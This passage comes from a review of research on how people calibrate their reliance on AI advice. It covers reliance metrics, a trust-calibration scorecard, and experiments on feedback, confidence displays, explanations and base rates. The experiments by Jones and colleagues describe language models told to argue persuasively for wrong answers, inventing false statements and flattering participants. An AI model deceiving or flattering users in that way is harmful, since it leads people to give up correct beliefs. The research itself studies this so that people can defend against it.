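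### Watching what people do

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI only roughly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at .425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, accounting for 18 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. The ratings correlated more weakly, at .26, with how often people used the AI's explanations.

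Researchers can measure reliance directly by counting decisions. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The analyst with the photographs has an agreement fraction of 92 per cent (184 of 200) and a switch fraction of 68 per cent (34 of 50). For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between the advice and their first estimate. Someone who first estimates 200 soldiers, is told 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of 0.5.

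These figures leave out whether the advice was right. Comparing how often a person accepts the AI's outputs with how often the AI is right is not enough, because the two rates can match even if the person does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The analyst who accepted a random 80 answers from a system that got 80 of 100 right matched its accuracy, but 16 of the answers she accepted were wrong. A colleague who accepted 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones would also match it, but he would have accepted 95 per cent of the right answers and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, while she accepted 80 per cent of each.

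Reporting those two percentages separately shows the difference. Schemmer and colleagues object that the percentages still count coincidental agreement as reliance. The analyst with the photographs ended up agreeing with 168 of the AI's 180 right answers, but she had already reached 140 of them herself.

### Two ratios for two kinds of success

Schemmer and colleagues instead calculate two ratios from the disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's advice when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. The analyst switched in 28 of 40 such cases, which gives 0.70. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. She did so in 4 of 10 such cases, which gives 0.40.

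Each ratio means little without the other. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance. Someone who ignores the photographs and follows the AI in a random 70 per cent of disagreements averages 0.70 for AI reliance and 0.30 for self-reliance. The analyst's 0.70 and 0.40 are only slightly better than chance, because she switched to the AI's answer 70 per cent of the time when it was right and 60 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

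*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows how reporting only one ratio can mislead. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed important features, which alone would have looked like an improvement. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent.

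An overall score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

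The ratios discard most of the data, so they need many cases. If the analyst had judged 20 photographs instead of 200, at the same rates, her self-reliance ratio would be based on a single photograph. The ratios also depend on the user's ability, because her answers without the AI determine which cases count. An expert's few mistakes will probably be on hard photographs, whereas a novice also misses easy ones and may recognize those errors once she sees the AI's advice. The novice could therefore have a higher ratio without being a better judge of advice, which complicates comparisons between groups of users.

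### Separating how much from which

Guo and colleagues start from a contradiction in the usual definitions of over- and under-reliance. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, accepting the AI's wrong answers lowered performance the most, which looks like relying on it too much. The researchers therefore separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases, and calculate how much each kind of error lowers performance.

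They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and then chooses between the two answers. The comparison uses four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following whichever is better overall, the person or the AI.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rᵐ is the ideal decision-maker's score if they must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
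- B is the person's actual score.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose each right answer about a photograph earns one point. R₀ is 180, because the AI is better overall. An ideal decision-maker who always knew when to follow the AI would follow it in 40 of the 50 disagreements and score 190, missing only the 10 photographs that both the analyst and the AI got wrong. The analyst followed it in 34, so by this definition she underrelied, even though her final answers include 16 of the AI's errors. She scored 172, but would have scored 184 if she had chosen the best 34 disagreements in which to follow the AI. Her reliance loss is therefore 6/10, or 0.6, and her discrimination loss is 12/10, or 1.2, so two thirds of her shortfall comes from following the AI on the wrong photographs.

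Measuring the loss in points, or whatever else is at stake, has an advantage over measuring how far a person is from the ideal rate of reliance, because it shows whether that gap matters. If the analyst and the AI were both guessing, every rate of reliance would earn the same score, so even a large gap would lose no points. The scoring can also weight some errors more heavily, so that missing a column of tanks loses more points than a false alarm.

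R is hard to find. The figure of 190 assumes that the photographs contain enough information to show who is right every time. Guo and colleagues treat a score of this kind as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. If the photographs gave no clue, the ideal decision-maker could do no better than follow the AI every time and score 180. Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews came close to this, because the AI was so much better than the participants that their own judgements added little. This made the experiment a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

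Bansal and colleagues ran a fairer test by choosing an AI about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the part of the experiment that used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping them see which answers were doubtful could therefore have improved their performance much more than warning them to trust the AI less.

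### What researchers measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review from April 2026, covers 22 experiments published between 2020 and 2025. In 20 of them, people answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Ten experiments judged reliance by whether people finally accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, and another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two measured how much the AI moved people towards better or worse decisions. Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 experiments. Thirteen experiments measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance.

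"Overreliance" can refer to different quantities. By the usual definition, the analyst's overreliance is 80 per cent, because her final answers agree with 16 of the AI's 20 wrong ones. Another definition covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong and she was initially right. She gave up her right answer in six of those ten cases, or 60 per cent. The review's appendix divides the same six errors by all 50 disagreements, which gives 12 per cent. Readers can compare two studies' figures for overreliance only after checking the numerator and denominator of each.

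In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and seven of the experiments simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most tasks were choices between fixed options. The review identifies major gaps in research on text from generative AI, which often has no single correct answer, and on how reliance changes over repeated use. Both are central to an analyst's work. The review included only experiments with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so research on trust in AI as a whole probably measures discrimination less often than these counts suggest.

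### Measuring what the system deserves

An organisation that wants its analysts to trust an AI tool to the right degree has to find out how good the tool is, whereas a researcher running an experiment already knows because she picked cases with known answers. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) provides a scorecard for organisations to use, developed mainly at Sandia National Laboratories. An expert who knows the system specifies the user and the task, then rates the system on five dimensions, each from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive).

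Steinmetz and colleagues work through two examples. In the first, ChatGPT with GPT-4, since replaced by newer models, answers nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements. In the second, a version of the PhaseNet model trained on Italian records picks out the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor data.

| Dimension | What the rating covers | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | PhaseNet |
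|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well anyone knows the system's performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Whether anyone has measured systematic errors and stability under new conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | How well users can understand and predict its outputs | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse, tampering and leaks | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | How well the interface and training suit the user | 3 | 1 |

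A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. Researchers had identified sources of bias in PhaseNet and measured bias in its data, but nobody had tested its robustness, so it stayed at level 1 on that dimension. ChatGPT could explain its answers on request, but its transparency stayed at level 1 because users had no access to its internal weights. ChatGPT had done well on a general science test, but level 3 for performance requires systematic tests on the task itself and an estimate of uncertainty. PhaseNet had both, with a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05.

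The performance rating reflects how much is known about a system, not how good it is, though an analyst could easily misread the levels as degrees of trustworthiness. A tool could reach level 4 even if thorough testing had shown it to be wrong half the time. A high level means the analyst can depend on the published accuracy figure, but she still needs that figure to decide how far to trust the tool.

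That figure is itself uncertain. Steinmetz and colleagues knew of only one public set of nuclear science questions, with 100 items. If a system answered 80 of them correctly, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent. We couldn't tell from a test of this size whether an analyst who expected 75 per cent was perfectly calibrated or several points out.

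Steinmetz and colleagues admit that some of the scorecard's criteria are subjective, and they don't test whether different experts give the same ratings or whether users who see the ratings calibrate their trust better. The scorecard's main strength is that it ties every rating to a task. The analyst watching for a coup would need separate ratings for sifting reports, weighing evidence and drafting. Her organisation could test the sifting by labelling a sample of old reports and counting how many relevant ones the tool misses. It may have too few past cases with known answers to test the tool's verdicts on what army officers intend. The model puts performance that is "unknown or unknowable" at level 1, and without a measure of performance nobody can say whether her trust in those verdicts is too high or too low.

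## Experiments that vary the AI: accuracy, stated confidence, explanations and feedback

People can match their trust to a system's performance only if they can learn how well it performs. In experiments, researchers can make the system more accurate, show people whether its answers were right, or add a confidence score, an explanation or a warning. Many of these changes affect how often people accept the system's outputs but don't make people any better at telling which ones are right.

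### Outcome feedback

Outcome feedback tells a person the correct answer after each decision. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this feedback matters. They preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Students got about half of them right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make things up.

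To give the adviser a track record, the researchers had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who saw no correct answers. In both, the fifth question was one that the participant had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. For a harder test, the fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint.

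| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (conversations) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (AI adviser) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The percentages are the share of participants who took the adviser's answer on the fifth question. With feedback, people followed an adviser with a perfect record far more than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they did not distinguish between the two. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

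Even with feedback, 61 per cent of the students in Experiment 1 followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times running. Some of them might have switched anyway, because they were so unsure of their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent would switch by chance, so the adviser still had some influence. In Experiment 3, where people were sure of their answers, 21 per cent followed the adviser that was never right, which was not reliably above the chance rate of about 3 per cent.

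Everyone who switched answers on the fifth question in Experiment 3 gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Among people with the reliable adviser, 67 per cent of those who had received feedback switched to its wrong answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. This counts as overreliance by the usual definition, but those with feedback had good reason to follow the adviser, because they had seen that it was right on all four earlier questions. The feedback gave them no information about whether its fifth answer was right.

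Experiment 1 shows the same thing more directly, because the adviser's final answer was right for about half the participants. People accepted 76 per cent of its right answers and 82 per cent of its wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it. So feedback brought overall trust in each adviser closer to the level its accuracy warranted, but it didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is still useful, because an analyst who relies more on a good tool than a bad one will make fewer mistakes, even if she can't tell which of the good tool's answers are wrong.

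Experiment 4 recruited 386 American adults online, 263 of whom made the decisions analysed. Some got advice from GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, and others from a fellow participant with the same instructions to persuade, and everyone got feedback. In the first conversation, when neither adviser had a record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. After that, a perfect record made a large difference to how often people switched to the AI's answer (90 per cent, against 55 without one) but little difference for human advisers (51 against 45).

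Trust in the AI therefore started high, and feedback mainly gave people a reason to lower it. The evidence that a good record raises trust above its starting point is weaker. The preregistered comparison found a rise from 83 to 90 per cent, which may be due to chance. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent.

### What people notice without feedback

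The students who got no feedback noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81 per cent of its right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones. In Experiment 2, they rated the never-right adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the fifth question they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

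Earlier research on advice from other people had been more hopeful. In an experiment that Yaniv and Kleinberger published in 2000, people guessed the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good without ever seeing the correct dates, because the advice itself contained clues. A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, suggests that the adviser doesn't know the date, and so does an implausible estimate, such as 1450 for the US constitution. Advice that only chooses between two options gives no such clues. By this reasoning, an analyst might learn to distrust a tool that estimates the size of a garrison at 90,000, but a tool that only answers yes or no to "Is a coup likely?" could be wrong for months without ever giving an implausible answer.

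Participants also did not learn from feedback why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they gave an average likelihood rating of 5.7 out of 7 to the explanation that the never-right adviser had made honest mistakes, and 5.9 to the true explanation, that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters to an analyst because a tool that makes honest mistakes needs repair, but one that an adversary has tampered with may be wrong exactly when errors do the most harm.

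These results have several limitations. All the participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and since Experiment 4 gave everyone feedback, the finding that people cannot calibrate without it comes only from students. Nobody earned more for being right. The five conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average and took place in one session, while an analyst may use a tool for years. The analyst's feedback would also be slower and less certain than a message with the correct answer.

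The most important limit is that the models were instructed to persuade. An ordinary system doesn't usually set out to defend its errors, so the wrong answers in these experiments may have been more convincing than most. But the models sometimes conceded when they had to defend something false, and a system that had made the same error by itself might have been more consistent.

### Stated and observed accuracy

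When outcomes are rare or arrive late, an organisation can tell its analysts how accurate a tool was in tests. People take some account of such figures, but *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed while using a system often affected their trust and reliance more than stated accuracy or confidence did. Early impressions could also anchor later ones.

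The skin-lesion experiment in the same paper fits this pattern. Participants read an introduction that plainly stated the classifier's overall accuracy, but their ratings depended more on which predictions they happened to see.

However, these participants never saw the diagnoses. They saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the model, and had to guess from these whether a prediction was right. The researchers had expected trust to become better calibrated over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. Together with the experiments on feedback, this suggests that users who never see outcomes may become familiar with a system without learning how accurate it is.

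A tool's stated accuracy can help people decide how far to trust it in general, but even people who take that figure fully into account can't tell from it which outputs are wrong.

### Kinds of error

Two systems with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and people may react to them differently. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories studied this in nuclear safeguards, the inspections and monitoring that verify whether countries use nuclear energy peacefully. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency had expressed interest in using deep learning to review surveillance footage and monitor open sources.

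Gastelum and colleagues had people search images with the help of outputs that appeared to come from an object-detection model. The researchers mocked up these outputs so that they could decide exactly which errors to include. They used a standard set of search images from psychology and a set of photographs in which the targets were cooling towers.

In *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, the project's final report, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues found that some types of error harmed people's performance more than others, and that the size of the harm also depended on how accurate the model was. Because these two properties of the algorithm interact, a developer who measures the damage that missed targets do in an early version of a tool can't assume that each miss will do the same damage in a more accurate version. The finding concerns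 how well people searched, so it doesn't establish that trust was the cause.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a smaller study of errors that a system marks as doubtful. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues gave 130 online participants pages of 15 animal photographs, each with a label from a model trained to recognise cats and dogs. Participants had 18 seconds per page to correct wrong labels and lost 25 cents for each image still wrong at the end. Five labels on every page were wrong, and those five always had yellow borders to show low confidence. The other ten had green borders.

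Half the participants saw the model confuse cats with dogs. The other half saw it misclassify squirrels and other small mammals, which it had not been trained to recognise. The second group felt they understood the model better, rating their grasp of how it worked at 3.18 out of 5, against 2.85 for the first group. This is a small to medium effect (d = 0.37, where d is the difference in standard deviations). One participant in the second group wrote that the algorithm handled dogs and cats well but "was lost when other animals were involved".

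Despite this better understanding, participants who saw squirrels corrected fewer errors: 4.25 of the five per page, compared with 4.57 for those who saw cats and dogs confused. The squirrel group was also about half a second faster at each correction. Harris and colleagues suggest that errors with an obvious cause may have made people complacent, though they add that the difference is small and could be spurious. The two groups did not differ in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

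### Confidence scores

The yellow borders in that experiment were unusually informative because they marked every error and nothing else. A confidence score helps users discriminate between right and wrong outputs only to the extent that it is lower for the wrong ones. Suppose a tool extracts 100 dates, 20 of them wrong, and an analyst has time to check 20. If the tool gives 80 per cent confidence to every date, its confidence is accurate on average, but she can only check at random and will find about four errors. If it gives low confidence to only the 20 wrong dates, she can find them all.

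Many image classifiers are less helpful than either, because they report high confidence whether or not they are right. Engineers can reduce the problem by training a model on examples from outside its categories. Meyers, Murry and colleagues, in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, compared the two types of model with 130 online participants. The task was again to correct labels on images of cats and dogs, with an average of three errors in 15 images. One group saw green borders whether or not the model was right, and the other saw borders that tracked the model's accuracy better.

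The researchers analysed what participants wrote afterwards. People with the better display were at least four times as likely to mention that the model was accurate when it was confident, and they called it unreliable about half as often. Overall comments on its performance did not differ between the groups. These counts show that people noticed the link between colour and accuracy, but not how well they used it. In a related experiment that Harris and colleagues describe, however, participants with the better-calibrated type of model corrected labels more accurately and more quickly. In another experiment, performance was worst when a model was often wrong and always confident.

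A language model's confidence is harder to convey, because one answer may contain a dozen claims of differing quality. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways to convey it. They recruited 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree and none in a medical job, and gave each eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model since superseded. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

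One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the researchers had prompted the model to provide. A third saw the answer as a diagram, with a central claim, the arguments for and against it, and an uncertainty score for each. The last group saw individual words shaded in red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them when generating the answer.

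| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent, the only reliable change in agreement. The rise was about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In another set of averages in the paper, the rise for wrong answers is 11 points, which would be worse. The smaller gap for people who saw a single score may be due to chance. Final accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups, with no reliable differences.

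Villavicencio and colleagues describe the shading as local reassurance, which may explain why red marks would make people more trusting. When only a few words are red, a reader may take the rest as confirmed. But a model can be uncertain about a word because two wordings would mean the same thing, and it can write a false claim with no sign of uncertainty.

The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but they checked its answers less. They opened links for 31.8 per cent of questions and ran a web search for 24.7 per cent, compared with 55.7 and 34.2 per cent in the group that saw no uncertainty. The researchers think that people treated the diagram itself as a form of checking.

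The reduction was not the same for all answers, though. People with the diagram searched for 15.7 per cent of the questions the AI got right and 33.9 per cent of those it got wrong. When the AI was wrong, they searched about as often as people without the diagram did overall, so most of the searches they skipped may have been unnecessary. This suggests that they could tell, to some extent, which answers needed checking. Searching more selectively didn't improve their answers, probably because the questions were so hard that a search often failed to settle them. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions right.

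The results probably differ from those of the image experiments because of the uncertainty scores. The researchers deliberately used the language model's scores without adjusting them, because current models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. Some participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers. If the scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, no display of them could have helped people much. The experiment can't rule out that better scores would have led to better decisions with the same diagram or shading.

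A system can also express doubt in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a language model when it was wrong. An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Like a numerical confidence level, such a phrase can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the system uses it more often for wrong answers. If the system begins every answer this way, it lowers trust in all of them equally, and people reject some right answers along with the wrong ones.

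### Why explanations can increase acceptance of errors

In the two experiments described earlier, explanations did not reliably help people reject the AI's wrong answers, even though letting a reader examine the reasons for an output seems a more promising way to improve discrimination.

Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues isolates the effect of an adviser's arguments for a wrong answer, because half of the students had a conversation with the adviser and half saw only a one-line statement of its answer. On the fifth question, where the adviser was always wrong, 42 per cent of students abandoned a correct belief and took its answer after a conversation, compared with 17 per cent after the statement alone.

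One reason is that a false argument can look much like a sound one. When the language models argued for a wrong answer, 94 per cent of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 7 per cent when they argued for a right one. These false statements appeared in fluent, well-organised prose, often after the model had acknowledged the participant's own view, and participants could recognise them only if they knew something about the subject. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* warns that people may treat an explanation as an attempt to convince them when they should treat it as evidence about whether the output is right. Someone who finds the reasons for a diagnosis sensible has learned only that it can be defended, not that it is correct, unless the reasons would have looked worse if it were wrong.

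People also use explanations in place of other checks. The argument diagram in the medical experiment was partly an explanation, and people who had it opened fewer sources. One of them wrote that they had not verified the answer because the tool had summarised "all key information". The summary came from the same model as the answer, so it could not independently support it.

The tone of an explanation may also matter. Across the four experiments, the AI was more likely to persuade participants who disagreed with it if it flattered them. This held even when the researchers looked only at the AI's opening message and controlled for what the participant had just said. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. GPT-5 flattered people in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5, and people still followed it readily.

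### When explanations help people verify

More encouragingly, the arguments in Experiment 3 increased acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. In the early questions, among students without feedback who disagreed with the adviser, bare statements persuaded 25 per cent when they were right and 32 per cent when they were wrong. After conversations, the figures were 81 and 48 per cent. This result alone is not conclusive, because different groups of students saw the right and the wrong arguments, and the gap between the groups was small in their first conversation.

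An analysis of all four experiments combined used only the questions on which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. Right answers were barely more likely than wrong ones to persuade people who had been 50 per cent confident in their own answer, but about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade people who had been 90 per cent confident. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had been right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the estimated chance that a wrong argument would persuade them fell from 82 to 60 per cent. Confidence did much less to stop people from giving up a wrong answer, which is desirable.

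This suggests that an explanation helps when the reader already knows enough to test it. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the participant has to say when it was half its final size. The answer is day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it abandoned that position in 54 per cent of conversations, because anyone who can double a number can see that the argument is wrong.

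The other question is which is smoother, a billiard ball or a globe of the Earth shrunk to the same size. When GPT-5 argued for the right answer, it repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest on the shrunken globe as about 0.15 millimetres, when the correct figure is about 0.04. Readers need to know the size of the Earth to detect this error, and those who detect it might reject a conclusion that happens to be right. Checking the steps of an explanation is therefore an imperfect way to check the output, even for someone with the knowledge to do it.

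Human advisers gained little extra trust from their perfect records in Experiment 4, perhaps because they often defended right answers with bad reasons, such as the claim that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". The participants seem to have taken the poor explanations as evidence against the advisers, and so relied too little on people who had been right every time.

More detail about how a system reached its answer does not necessarily help. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by He, Hemmer and colleagues that let people inspect each step of a language model's work on a complex task. Inspecting the steps encouraged people to be more critical, but it also overloaded them and did not improve their performance. A long chain of steps has more places where an error could show, and each takes time to check.

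Sources have an advantage over explanations in this respect because readers can compare the AI's claim with something the AI did not write. In the medical experiment, some participants found that the links in an answer were broken or irrelevant and took this as a sign that the model had made a mistake. Citations allow this check only if people open them. The analyst who opens the cited report and finds that it never mentions the garrison has caught an unsupported sentence. If she takes the presence of a citation as proof, the citation has the same effect as a persuasive explanation.

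### Disclosing a system's limits

Most language-model products already carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Participants in the experiments on feedback read a similar warning, which said that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Those without feedback still took the advice 89 per cent of the time when they were unsure, even though the adviser had never been right. Since everyone read the warning, the experiments cannot show how much worse participants would have done without it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) in which disclaimers about a language model's limits reduced excessive trust. Villavicencio and colleagues also found that many of their own participants were wary before they saw any measure of uncertainty, so warnings may add less.

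A warning that applies equally to every output can only change the overall level of trust. To improve discrimination, it has to identify which outputs deserve less trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested something closer to this. Given one image of a melanoma and one of a harmless mole, its classifier would rate the melanoma as more suspicious about 95 per cent of the time. But rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

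The researchers divided participants into five groups. One read a basic introduction with no examples. Three others saw examples of high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned about the effect of altering the photographs.

Compared with the basic introduction, only this last disclosure reliably changed how people rated individual predictions. Whether the examples were confident or doubtful made no difference. The disclosure reliably changed the calibration of people's trust ratings on three of the six benchmarks, and the calibration of their accuracy estimates on four.

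The participants rated predictions but never had to act on them, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure would have led them to reject more of the wrong ones. The disclosure also described a weakness they could not easily look for, because a single photograph doesn't show how rotating it would change the prediction. A note telling an analyst that her tool misreads dates in the local calendar could be more useful, because she can see which reports use that calendar and check those dates first.

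## Experiments on tasks and users, and how they change the AI's effect

How much an AI output deserves trust depends on the task as well as the system. This is clearest when the task is to find something rare. Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 reports, of which 50 matter. It flags 45 of the 50, but also 4 per cent of the other 9,950, which is 398 reports.

| | Reports that matter | Reports that don't | Total |
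|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 398 | 443 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,552 | 9,557 |

The system has sorted 9,597 reports correctly, so it is about 96 per cent accurate, but only 45 of its 443 flags, about 10 per cent, are right. An analyst who hears "96 per cent accurate" and trusts each flag that much will be wrong about nine flags in ten. A system that flagged nothing would be 99.5 per cent accurate, so the overall figure doesn't show whether the system is worth having.

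She would also be wrong to ignore the flags. Compared with a report picked at random, a flagged report is about 20 times as likely to matter, and an unflagged one is about a tenth as likely. She can therefore rely on the system as a filter while putting little trust in any single flag.

The share of flags that are right depends on the share of reports that matter (*p*), the share of those that the system catches (*s*), and the share of the rest that it flags by mistake (*f*).

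share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In the example, *p* is 0.005, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.04. If 2,000 of the 10,000 reports mattered, the same system would produce 1,800 right flags and 320 wrong ones, so 85 per cent of its flags would be right. An analyst who takes the same tool from a country at war to a quiet one should therefore lower her trust in a flag from 85 per cent to 10. Better detection would hardly help her, because even if the system caught all 50 relevant reports, only 11 per cent of its flags would be right. To make half of them right, its developers would have to cut false flags from 4 per cent of irrelevant reports to less than 0.5 per cent.

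*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in searching brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries that about 2 per cent of people have. In the paper's experiment, however, the software had marked a suspected aneurysm on all 20 scans, and on half of them every mark was correct. The participants had much better reason to believe a mark than a radiologist has in ordinary screening, so the experiment can't show how people treat marks that are nearly always wrong.

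Filtering also changes the material a person judges. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously shift their threshold when an AI gives them a list with an unusually high proportion of cancers. The analyst who reads only flagged reports is in a similar position, because one in ten of them matters instead of one in 200. She may start to treat borderline reports as significant when she would once have dismissed them.

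### Stakes, checking and difficulty

How much the analyst should trust a flag also depends on what she will do with it. If each report takes five minutes to read, she will spend about 37 hours on the 443 flagged ones, or 49 minutes for each report that matters. That is worthwhile if a missed report could describe preparations for a coup. But if she passed on every flag as a warning without reading the report, nine in ten warnings would be false.

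Similarly, the radiologists who worked with Kim and colleagues overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than raising a false alarm. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding from the AI even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. High stakes can therefore produce reliance without trust. Here they did so only when the AI reported a finding, since nobody felt a legal duty to agree when it found nothing.

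People can also rely on the same output to different degrees for different parts of a task. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. For each case they chose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and a management plan for the patient. Wrong estimates made their management plans less accurate but did not reliably lower their accuracy on the category. In 19.4 per cent of the cases in which trainees had chosen the right category, they changed the management plan to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3 per cent.

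The paper interprets this as trainees surrendering responsibility for decisions that lead to action. Another possible reason is that trainees can check a category against features in the image, but can't tell from the image alone what to do next. If so, the analyst might resist an AI's misreading of a report but still accept its recommendation about whom to warn.

A task's difficulty matters mainly relative to how well the person does it alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. The AI scored 73 per cent both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55 per cent alone on the reviews and 69 with the AI, while on the birds they scored 81 alone and 90 with the AI.

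The AI helped people in both tasks, but people and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone only on the birds. If people and the AI made errors independently, someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would score 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. With the AI's help, people fell 19 points short of this on the reviews and 5 points short on the birds. They could hardly have closed the gap on the reviews, because they did little better than guessing on their own and so had little basis for judging the AI's answers. The two tasks differ in more than difficulty, though, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

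### Experience and wrong advice

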